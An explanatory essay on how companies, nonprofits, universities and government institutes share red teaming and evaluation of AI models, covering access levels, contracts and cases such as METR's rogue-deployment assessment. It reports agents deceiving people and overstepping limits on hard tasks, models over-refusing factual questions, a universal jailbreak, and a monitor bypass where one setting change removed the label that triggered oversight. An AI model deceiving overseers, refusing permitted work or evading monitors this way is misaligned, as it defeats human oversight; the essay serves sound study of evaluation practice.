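# Red teaming AI across companies, universities and nonprofits

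## What shared red teaming is, and who takes part

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. In artificial intelligence, the target is usually a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, or a product built around one. A tester might start with a list of things the model should never produce, such as instructions for making a weapon, and try one prompt after another until the model produces them. Other testers attack the rest of the product, including its data, the tools it can operate, and the filters that screen its answers. Testers record what worked and how serious it was so that the developer can fix the problems.

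AI companies red team their models with their own staff and with outsiders. Some outsiders also test models without asking the company first. Red teaming is shared when several organisations divide this work, by agreement or simply by all testing the same model.

### Red teaming and other kinds of test

An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and red teaming is the adversarial kind, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Two examples from OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) illustrate the difference. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, runs a non-adversarial test that estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long they take humans. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, red teamed OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts looked for a way around the model's safeguards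 and found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that drew forbidden cybersecurity help from the model across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

In practice, people use the term more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is red teaming?*, a brief from an industry body, defines it broadly enough to cover any structured probing for harmful capabilities, with or without an imagined attacker. OpenAI's usage has changed. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, gave external red teaming four purposes: discovering new risks, stress-testing safeguards, adding expert knowledge and obtaining an independent view. Their example of expert knowledge was scientists who judged how well the company's o1 models could develop protocols for biology experiments. A year later, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem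 with external testing* (2025) called very similar work "subject-matter expert probing", in which specialists try out their own scenarios and score the help they get. The company stated that this differs from red teaming, which stress-tests specific safeguards. It also listed "independent evaluations", in which outside groups apply their own methods, as another separate activity.

"External red teaming" can mean either testing what a model is able to do or testing whether its safeguards hold, so a contract or report has to name the activity, the version of the model and the question. When OpenAI's invited specialists scored ChatGPT Agent on biology, they used a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer every request. Their scores are evidence of what the model could contribute to a dangerous project, but not of whether ChatGPT Agent's refusals hold. An attack on the released product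 does test those refusals, though it may reveal very little about what the underlying model knows.

### The participants and what they want

Company teams usually test a model first. They look for false or banned outputs while there is still time to address them, so that the company can release the product. When Microsoft was preparing Bing Chat, a search assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, more than 20 of its specialists in fields such as law, policy, engineering and security first explored the raw model with no particular target, according to the Frontier Model Forum. More than 50 later attacked the application in weekly rounds, with its safeguards in place, and still found new risks. Staff can begin early and see material that a company would not show to outsiders, but they work for the people who want to launch the product.

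Paid contractors range from crowdworkers on an hourly rate to individual scientists and firms that specialise in attacking AI systems. They want the fee and, presumably, the next contract. Companies hire them for their labour or for knowledge that AI engineers lack. Biology is the usual example. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts over six months in 2023. It taught them how to jailbreak its models and gave them a secure interface without the monitoring that applies to the public.

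Nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio, which tests what models know about virology, mostly want to find out whether a model makes a severe risk more likely, and to be able to tell people. Money matters less to some of them. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and some decline on principle. University groups share some of the nonprofits' outlook, but they mainly value published findings, and a new method of attack may interest them more than a full account of one product's faults.

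Government institutes test AI models for national security reasons and to improve measurement. The main ones are the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department and replaced the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the British and American institutes' joint testing of o1 before its release in December 2024. CAISI has since done red teaming in the strict sense, working with OpenAI to find and fix security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf. CAISI's partnerships with companies are based on Biden-era agreements, which officials told reporters in May 2026 the Trump administration had renegotiated, according to CGTN (2026).

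Members of the public take part through prize challenges, bounty programmes and live events, or by finding a fault by chance and following it up. Some want the prize or the reputation, while others belong to a group that a model treats badly and have no other way to show it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues for public exercises because they widen the range of testers and give ordinary users a channel for criticism that they otherwise lack.

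### Invited testers, uninvited testers and "third parties"

The most important practical difference among outside testers is whether the company has agreed to the test. An invited tester works under an agreement, accepting conditions in exchange for access. It may receive a model weeks before release, or a version without safeguards, and in the closest arrangements its staff work inside the company for a time as embedded evaluators. Companies invite both organisations and individuals. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI asked safety researchers to apply for access to its coming models, alongside its standing network of red teamers, specialist testing organisations and the two government institutes.

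Uninvited testers have only the access any customer has. They find problems after the public has encountered them, and the company may close their accounts. But they test the real product, with every filter and monitoring system running, and they haven't signed a secrecy agreement.

Writers call both of these "external" or "third party". Ahmad and colleagues define external red teams as outside stakeholders who work "sometimes in collaboration with a lab", which covers both a contractor paid by the company and an unaffiliated person with a chatbot subscription. OpenAI's third-party assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and submit their publications for the company's approval, and the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published mostly refer to the assessor as "Supplier". That is an ordinary term in purchasing contracts and doesn't make the findings wrong, but a reader can't tell from the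 words "third party" alone who paid, what the tester could see, or who could stop the report. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is one attempt to set minimum conditions for using the phrase.

### A short history

The term "red team" comes from war games. From at least the 1960s, American forces used it for the side that played the Soviet Union, against a blue team that played the United States. Computer security adopted the idea, and the term has a fairly settled meaning there: skilled attackers imitate a real adversary and try to break into a particular system.

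The best-known early case in AI is GPT-4. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to attack it that month. The Frontier Model Forum puts their number at 41, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the document on risks and testing that accompanied the release, gives the number as "more than 50 experts", which may include people who advised in other roles. The experts tested early versions of the model and then versions with some safeguards, and OpenAI used their findings to retrain it. Each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the work over several months, and most of those who spoke to the Financial Times (2023) had received about $100 an hour. For 41 people, that makes a total of between 410 and 1,640 hours, or at most about one person's working year.

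In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that these red teamers were mostly highly educated or experienced in industry, that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this had probably affected which risks they noticed. It later recruited more widely. For GPT-4o in 2024, it worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, according to the *GPT-4o System Card*.

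In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six publicly documented red-teaming exercises, including those for GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreed definition of red teaming, no standard for what to disclose, and wide differences in who did the testing and with what resources. Testers with little time tended to return to whichever harm was easiest to produce. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. They concluded that offering red teaming as an answer to every possible risk verges on "security theater".

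The six cases were chosen because they were public, so they cannot show how the whole industry behaves. A release after red teaming does not prove that the exercise failed, since the developer may have fixed what mattered. Feffer and colleagues point out that companies published so little about their fixes that outsiders often could not tell. The same study gives a good reason to continue red teaming, which in every case exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but red teaming cannot prove that a model is safe, because testers may miss weaknesses in the time they have. CSET makes the same point and adds that people often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards.

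Feffer and colleagues observe that a company's internal team may never recommend blocking a release because it has a conflict of interest, while an outside team that would recommend it usually has no power to stop the release. They suggest combining the two kinds of team, with some way of disclosing what the testers recommended.

### What now requires or promises outside testing

AI companies promised outside testing before there were arrangements to carry it out. In July 2023, seven companies pledged in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts. O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted at the time that the pledges did not specify who would do the auditing.

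The current American pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026, after several of the companies had disclosed that models under test had got into outside computer systems. The accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that, as of 6 December, the pledges remained voluntary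 and the auditors had no deadline for finishing any work.

European rules are stronger. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is optional, but following it is a recognised way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act on these models since 2 August 2026. Companies that sign the code agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to models that could pose large-scale risks, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless an equally safe model is already available. Their reports to the regulator must cite the outside evaluators' reports or justify having used none. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes both duties. Among US states, Illinois has gone furthest. Under a law signed in July 2026, large frontier developers will need an independent audit every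 year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

An audit differs from a red team, however, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures without ever attacking a model. The accord's outline leaves open whether auditors will attack models. Security researchers cited by Feffer and colleagues warned as early as 2000 that people who mistake red teaming for an audit may share less about their vulnerabilities. The new duties will create a good deal of work for outside reviewers, but how much of it is adversarial depends on what companies and auditors write into their contracts over the coming months.

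### Many testers, one moving target

At least five outside organizations assessed OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025. The company named METR, Apollo Research, the security firm Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes in its response to a safety survey, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). The assessors received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final release candidates. Both government institutes examined the model's cyber capabilities. Some repetition is useful, because a second team can catch the first one's mistakes, but somebody has to decide how much is worth paying for. A finding on an early checkpoint may also be out of date by launch, since the developer keeps changing the model and its safeguards while the testers work.

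No single manager assigns tasks to all these groups. A government institute spends public money, a nonprofit spends donations, a contractor bills the company, and a volunteer pays for a subscription. Their duties of secrecy also differ. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, the tester's own work product and even the terms of the agreement are confidential, so two invited testers attacking the same model may need the company's permission to compare notes. An uninvited tester can talk to anyone, but has no way of knowing what the others have already tried. After incidents during outside evaluations in 2026, OpenAI said it will review how it agrees on scope, internet access and isolation with the organisations that test its models.

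## Deciding who should test what

Before discussing access or contracts, planners have to decide which questions need an outside tester. A company's own staff can usually find out sooner than outsiders whether a filter works, but they are badly placed to convince others that it works well enough. Much of the published advice on dividing the work comes from companies and mostly describes what they find useful to ask for, so planners need to check it against what outside testers have managed to do.

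### What companies ask outsiders to do

In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum gives outside testing three functions, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the company's own assessment. An outside reviewer may rerun a test, ask whether it measures what it is meant to, or check the reasoning that led the company from its results to its decision. Suppose a company tests whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon by asking it about laboratory protocols. A reviewer would ask whether those protocols are the step that holds such a person back, and whether the questions are hard enough. Rerunning a test is most useful when the original result fell just short of a danger threshold.

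Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at METR, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report. They didn't have the deeper access that the company has since given METR, and they called the review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers can find a bad argument by reading documents, but as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, documents describe the system as its designers intended it. Reviewers who run no tests also can't catch a mistake in how somebody else ran one.

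Robustness means testing the same safety claim by a different method, which the outsider chooses. METR has its own tasks for measuring how well models do AI research unaided, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Robustness also includes red teaming in the strict sense, under the name "adversarial testing". A conclusion is more credible when several teams reach it by different methods. But the result depends heavily on the tester's skill, and few people know both a dangerous field and how to get the most out of a model.

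Supplementation means bringing in outside experts to help with a company's own testing. A virologist, for example, might help write a test that the company then runs for its own purposes. Anthropic's months of work with biosecurity experts in 2023 seem to fit this description. Supplementation can improve an internal assessment a great deal, but the company still decides what to ask and how to interpret the answers.

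OpenAI also divides its outside assessments into three forms, which roughly match the Forum's functions. Its "independent evaluations" are robustness work. For GPT-5, outside groups tested the model on long autonomous tasks, scheming and deception, planning laboratory work, and offensive hacking. Some tested it both with and without its safeguards, and some could read its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, to see whether it was underperforming on purpose. "Methodology reviews" are a kind of confirmation.

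The third form, "subject-matter expert probing", is harder to classify. The biology specialists who scored ChatGPT Agent, and others who scored GPT-5, compared how much the model would help a novice with how much it would help an expert like themselves. They were giving the company their expertise, which is supplementation, but they were also checking its claims about how much the model could help a novice.

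A planner doesn't need to settle such borderline cases, but does need to know that the functions require different access and support different claims. Confirmation may need only documents and test results, while independent testing needs time with the model. A company that pays for a document review and advertises it as "independent testing" overstates what was done.

### Why outsiders reviewed the gpt-oss experiments instead of repeating them

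OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and train them further. With a closed model, the company controls the filters around it and can withdraw it. But someone who has downloaded a model can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, so testing whether the released version refuses them is weak evidence of how safe the release is.

OpenAI therefore tested how dangerous a malicious person could make the model. It used adversarial fine-tuning, which is extra training meant to make the model as dangerous as possible. It then measured whether the retrained model reached "High" capability in areas such as biology or hacking under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks.

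OpenAI decided against asking outside groups to repeat the experiment, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. That reason is self-serving, since it keeps the experiment under the company's control, but I think it is mostly right. If a small team had tried it with far less computing power and the model had fallen short of High, nobody would have known whether the model was safe or the attempt was weak.

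Instead, OpenAI gave outside assessors records of the model's test runs and details of the training method, and collected their recommendations in a structured form over several weeks. METR was one of the reviewers, and its *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes an October 2025 summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's response. According to OpenAI, the feedback changed the final fine-tuning process. The company recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others. In its paper on the experiments, OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model stayed below High, and it released the weights in August 2025.

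The review improved the experiment, but there is no sign that it changed the decision. As the Forum's warning about document reviews suggests, the reviewers might well have missed any mistake OpenAI's staff made in carrying out the training. Still, two features of the case are worth copying. The reviewers came in while the design could change, which is when the Forum considers such reviews most valuable. OpenAI also published its reasons for rejecting advice, so readers can judge the disagreements for themselves.

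### What nonprofits and academics can do that companies cannot

Supporters of outside testing often go further and claim that nonprofits and academics can do things that companies cannot do at all. Some parts of this claim hold up much better than others.

#### Comparing rival companies

A company rarely gets to see its competitors' unreleased models, but METR saw those of four companies for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to some nonpublic information, including how their own staff used those models.

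For all four companies, METR asked whether the AI agents working inside them could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It broke the question into what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

METR measured the agents' ability with six benchmarks (four of them its own), eight open-ended challenges and what the companies told it about everyday use. To judge whether agents would attempt harm, it relied heavily on real incidents, which it gathered from published documents, private reports from the companies and cases of cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. It assessed the safeguards by collecting information about how the companies monitored their agents. One of its researchers also spent three weeks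 inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving model and trying to defeat the monitoring software.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. The agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy and stealth. When a task was hard, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish it or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

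The monitoring results show why the design of such a test matters. The researcher at Anthropic got past the monitors with modest effort, but a human attacker can plan in private. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The most advanced models did their hard thinking in text that a monitor could read, so METR judged that defeating the monitors would be very hard for them. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so these findings apply to the models of early 2026 and should not reassure anyone about later ones.

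None of the four companies would probably get the same access to the other three. But METR's work only partly compares the companies on the same terms. Its main conclusions cover them together, so a customer can't use them to choose between suppliers, and the three-week test of monitors took place at only one company. According to METR's list, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, later did a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI and found several new vulnerabilities. All of this depended on the companies' consent, and a firm that expected to compare badly could have declined.

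#### Publishing unwelcome findings

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research is a good test of whether an outsider will publish findings a company would rather not hear. The speedup matters for safety because a company that uses its models to help build their successors may improve its models faster than anyone can check them.

Anthropic opened its records to METR from 12 August to 29 October, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and it could ask researchers what the numbers meant. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR reviewed data on computing power and staffing, read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees.

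Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable answers. It is based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

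The interval makes the figure look more certain than it is because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It subjectively estimated that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80 percent of the current speed-up.

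In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two, and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

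Anthropic's staff could have reached that view, and perhaps some did. Publishing it under their own names would have been harder, especially as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

Still, the finding was more awkward than damaging for Anthropic. The company had invited METR in, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already named the use of AI to build AI as his first concern when he called for a slowdown in September. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk from models automating research is a better example of an unwelcome finding. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was low, and METR (2026) judged that the report did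 not adequately support that conclusion. METR published its original review along with an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

So a nonprofit can publish a conclusion that a company dislikes, but it is less clear whether it can publish its reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its November conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have a credible organisation's judgement but only part of the material they would need to check it.

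#### Choosing harms that nobody pays to study

Companies' severe-risk frameworks focus on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the government institutes focus on national security. Harm to one person in a private conversation can fall outside both. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, chose to evaluate models on mental health, where such harm can occur.

OpenAI consults a network of physicians and an expert council on well-being about its work on mental health. But it lists both groups separately from its third-party assessments, and advice that a company requests differs from a test that it did not choose.

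In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues make the economic argument for letting outsiders decide what to test. A company has a weak incentive to build a demanding test for a harm that would fall on other people. A tester that relies on company contracts for its income has a reason to please those companies. Where both incentives are poor, they want publicly accountable bodies to have a bigger role. Those bodies could also fund independent work through grants, or negotiate access on a tester's behalf so that it depends less on the company.

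METR studies what happens inside AI companies, another subject that the market would probably not have funded. Companies usually assess one model when they release it to the public. METR argues that regular assessments of a whole company are more promising for risks from misaligned models, since a model can cause trouble while working inside the company before any customer has used it. Donors made that research possible, and METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Donations broaden the range of harms examined, but donors have favourite subjects too, so neglected harms may still not get attention in proportion to their seriousness.

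#### Bringing methods from other disciplines

Outsiders may also know measurement methods that AI engineers do not. One example is the human uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a task an attacker would need to do, typically by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend it for testing whether a model could help with biological weapons by supplying publicly available information. These studies require knowledge of biology more than advanced AI engineering, and the testers don't need special access unless the developer plans to release the model's weights.

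METR has used social science methods, such as surveys, analysis of observational data and economic modelling, to study how far AI has automated software work and AI research. Its November assessment shows why social science training helps. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, Brinsa reports. People can feel much faster without the company's models improving as quickly, because an experiment set up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and may lead nowhere.

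This is the weakest part of the claim, though, because a company can hire a biologist or a survey researcher, and supplementation consists largely of doing so. Hiring can't give the company independence or access to its competitors' internal models. Those are the real advantages of outsiders, but the evidence for them comes mostly from one unusually well-funded nonprofit. It would be rash to expect the same from a university group with a small grant and ordinary customer access.

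### What company teams do better

The Frontier Model Forum maintains that outside assessments can complement a company's own testing but not replace it. As an industry body, the Forum could be expected to take this view, but METR's own work supports it.

When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It compared these with what it knew about earlier models. It also had access to the model for ten business days, with the reasoning visible, and ran a small number of its own tests. METR was unpaid and signed off on the final text, but most of the measurements behind its judgement came from Anthropic. If Anthropic had measured something badly, METR could easily have repeated the error.

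Company staff also know facts that outside testing would not reveal. In the November assessment, one of the most useful was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which let METR place models the company had never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

Computing power, which decided the gpt-oss case, also matters, as does the ability to act on findings. When a company's own team finds a flaw, it can go straight to the colleagues who can retrain the model or tighten a filter. An outside team writes a recommendation, and the company decides whether to adopt it. Speed matters most where harm may be close and no good test exists yet. Thurnherr and colleagues would then give the job to whoever can do it quickest, which will often be the company.

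Companies have an interest in passing their own tests, but Thurnherr and colleagues do not think this rules them out as testers. They ask whether a public body would notice if a company's test didn't work, and how long that would take. A clearly documented benchmark that others can rerun is fairly safe to leave to the developer, and governments could even require the developer to build it. It is less safe to leave the developer a judgement that depends on private data and cannot be repeated. I find this a better guide than a general preference for insiders or outsiders, because it assigns scarce independent testers to the cases where nobody else could detect a mistake that favours the company.

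### Rival companies testing each other

A competitor has the expertise and computing power that nonprofits often lack, and no reason to make the model it is testing look good. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the outer safeguards switched off. In August they published parallel reports, both titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025).

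Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well overall as its own models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. Every model from either company except o3 showed some sycophancy.

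OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both did well when a user's instructions conflicted with higher-ranking ones, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, they declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, which kept errors low but made the models much less useful.

Some of these findings were unflattering to the company that published them, which counts in the exercise's favour. The exercise couldn't rank the models fairly, and neither company claimed that it did. Each knew its own models far better than its rival's and had developed its tests with its own models in mind, so a difference in scores might come from the test as much as from the model. The scenarios were artificial, and the models were already public. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the reports appeared. METR had access to unreleased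 models at four companies, so it could investigate dangers that this exchange could not.

A single pilot can't show whether two companies that test each other regularly would compete to find faults or learn to go easy on each other. Cross-testing is a poor substitute for a tester with no product to sell. It seems most useful for checking whether a company's tests work on models other than its own, and for catching problems that its staff have stopped noticing.

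### Matching questions to testers

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest first identifying who has the expertise, access, money and security clearance the work needs. They would then choose among those candidates based on how quickly each could do it, whether each is independent enough for the seriousness of the risk, and whether anyone could check the result. Their advice is about who should develop a test, which is not always the body that should run it, but they acknowledge that the two roles are often hard to separate.

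Their worked examples show that the choice of who should build a test depends heavily on its details. A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may require classified information and deep access to the model, so they assign it to government institutes. For a test of whether the model helps people use unclassified information, they would fund several third parties and perhaps also require companies to build tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for attacks that use ordinary access to test how useful a model is to hackers. Some of the contributors work for Apollo Research, SecureBio or the UK institute, which stand to gain from this advice, but readers can check the reasoning themselves.

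The table applies the same questions, in the same order, to the cases above. It assumes the planner can choose freely, which often won't be true because a suitable tester may be busy or a company may refuse access.

| Question | Access needed | Best-placed tester |
|---|---|---|
| Does a known flaw still exist after a fix? | The internal system, with the power to change it | The company's own team, with an outsider to retest serious flaws |
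| Is a company's result close to a danger threshold correct? | A near-identical model version, the exact prompts and the scoring rules | An invited evaluator able to rerun the test |
| Does a very costly experiment capture the worst case? | The method and records of test runs, before the design is final | The company runs it and invited specialists review it, as with gpt-oss |
| Does the evidence justify the company's safety conclusion? | The full internal risk report, the data behind it and interviews with staff | A nonprofit that takes no payment from the company |
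| What risks do internal models pose across several companies? | Unreleased models and nonpublic information from each company | A nonprofit or government institute that all the companies will admit |
| Do the released product's safeguards hold? | Ordinary customer access, with every filter running | Invited red teams before release, then uninvited testers and public exercises |
| Could the model help a novice misuse unclassified biology? | Usually a helpful-only model, plus biology experts and human participants | Several publicly funded third parties, alongside company tests that others can verify |
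| Could the model help with advanced weapons, where the test needs secret data? | Deep model access and security clearance | A government institute |
| Does the model harm users in ways that no customer pays to study? | The released product and specialists in the harm | A nonprofit or university group with grant funding |
| Do a company's safety tests work on models other than its own? | A rival's public models, with some outer safeguards off | A rival company, under a reciprocal agreement |

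## Agreeing what testers may see

Once planners have matched a question to a tester, the company and the tester have to agree on access, which can range from a chatbot subscription to a desk in the company's office. This access limits what the tester can honestly conclude. The lowest level is the public product and the highest is the company's internal documents and staff, but a tester can have a high level of access without the lower ones. For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR studied internal metrics and interviewed employees but never used the unreleased models.

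### From the public product to the company's offices

A tester with access only to the public product can show that its safeguards can be bypassed, but not how dangerous the underlying model would be without them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on the number of requests may leave testers with too few results for sound statistics.

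A programming interface lets testers use their own software to send prompts to the model, so they can repeat an attack thousands of times and measure how often it works. They can't try everything a user might type, so a low success rate applies only to the kinds of attack they tried. The rate may also differ in the chatbot, which can have different filters and instructions.

Early checkpoints let testers start while the company can still change the model. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. Finding a dangerous ability in a checkpoint is a useful warning, but a clean result proves little because the model is still training. Testers who get several checkpoints from one training run can also see whether a bad tendency is growing.

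Testing a helpful-only model gives a better estimate of what the model could contribute to an attack, but it doesn't show whether the released version would refuse. The biology scores for ChatGPT Agent have the same limitation. The estimate also depends on how good the tester is at drawing out the model's abilities.

The chain of thought helps testers interpret a poor score. A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the ability, hid it, or declined the task, and the final answers can look alike. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, all four companies provided the raw chains of thought of their most capable internal models. However, harmless-looking reasoning is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model may plan something without writing it down.

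Testers can do much more with access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or to measurements taken inside it. For example, log-probabilities show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word, so a tester can spot an unlikely but dangerous continuation without collecting thousands of samples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Some hidden flaws, such as backdoors (bad behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off), are very hard to find from outputs alone, even with the full training data. Training records help explain where a behaviour came from. But none of this shows how the company uses the model or who monitors it.

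To find some flaws, testers need access to internal systems, documents and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one that METR found during a three-week exercise at Anthropic. The monitoring software checked activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting removed the label, which made it much less likely that anyone would monitor the agent. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

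Staff can also explain practices that nobody has written down. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it received existing internal materials and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. Even this level of access has limits, because employees may censor themselves in front of a visitor or move sensitive discussions elsewhere, and the systems change so often that findings quickly become outdated.

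### Named levels of access

"Deep access" can describe several of these rungs, so researchers have proposed standard levels. The January 2026 taxonomy by Charnock and colleagues separates three things a company can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time. It defines black-box access as being able to query a model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds limited access to the model's internals, and white-box access is full access, including fine-tuning the model in any way the tester chooses.

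The taxonomy combines these into three Access Levels. Each includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box access and minimal information | Prompts and outputs, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, the chain of thought, and the ability to switch filters on and off | The model's standing instructions and tools, topics included in or excluded from training, statements about the company's own tests, and a description of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and models that pose little large-scale risk |
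| AL2: grey-box access and substantial information | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the filters' responses | Tool configurations, settings used when the model runs, and detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | Models with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3: white-box access and comprehensive information | The model's full internal activity and training signals, unrestricted fine-tuning methods, and direct access to the filters | A detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, and rules for employees' access | More than 20 business days | Models with a step change in capability, when the release decision depends on the result |

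In this scheme, helpful-only models, checkpoints and raw reasoning are all in the lowest level of access, because the tester still sees only what goes into the model and what comes out. They do give testers more access than a subscription would.

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three phrases in the EU's Code of Practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. They acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation, so a company can't assume that AL1 will satisfy the regulator.

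Some well-known tests fell short of AL1 on time alone. Outside evaluators, for example, had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers who have three weeks or less can usually find the obvious weaknesses, but lack the time to design new methods or rerun tests that went wrong. Strength in one of the three dimensions also doesn't make up for weakness in another. If a company hands over extensive technical details three days before launch, testers won't have time to use them.

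Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly feasible for the leading companies. In January they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

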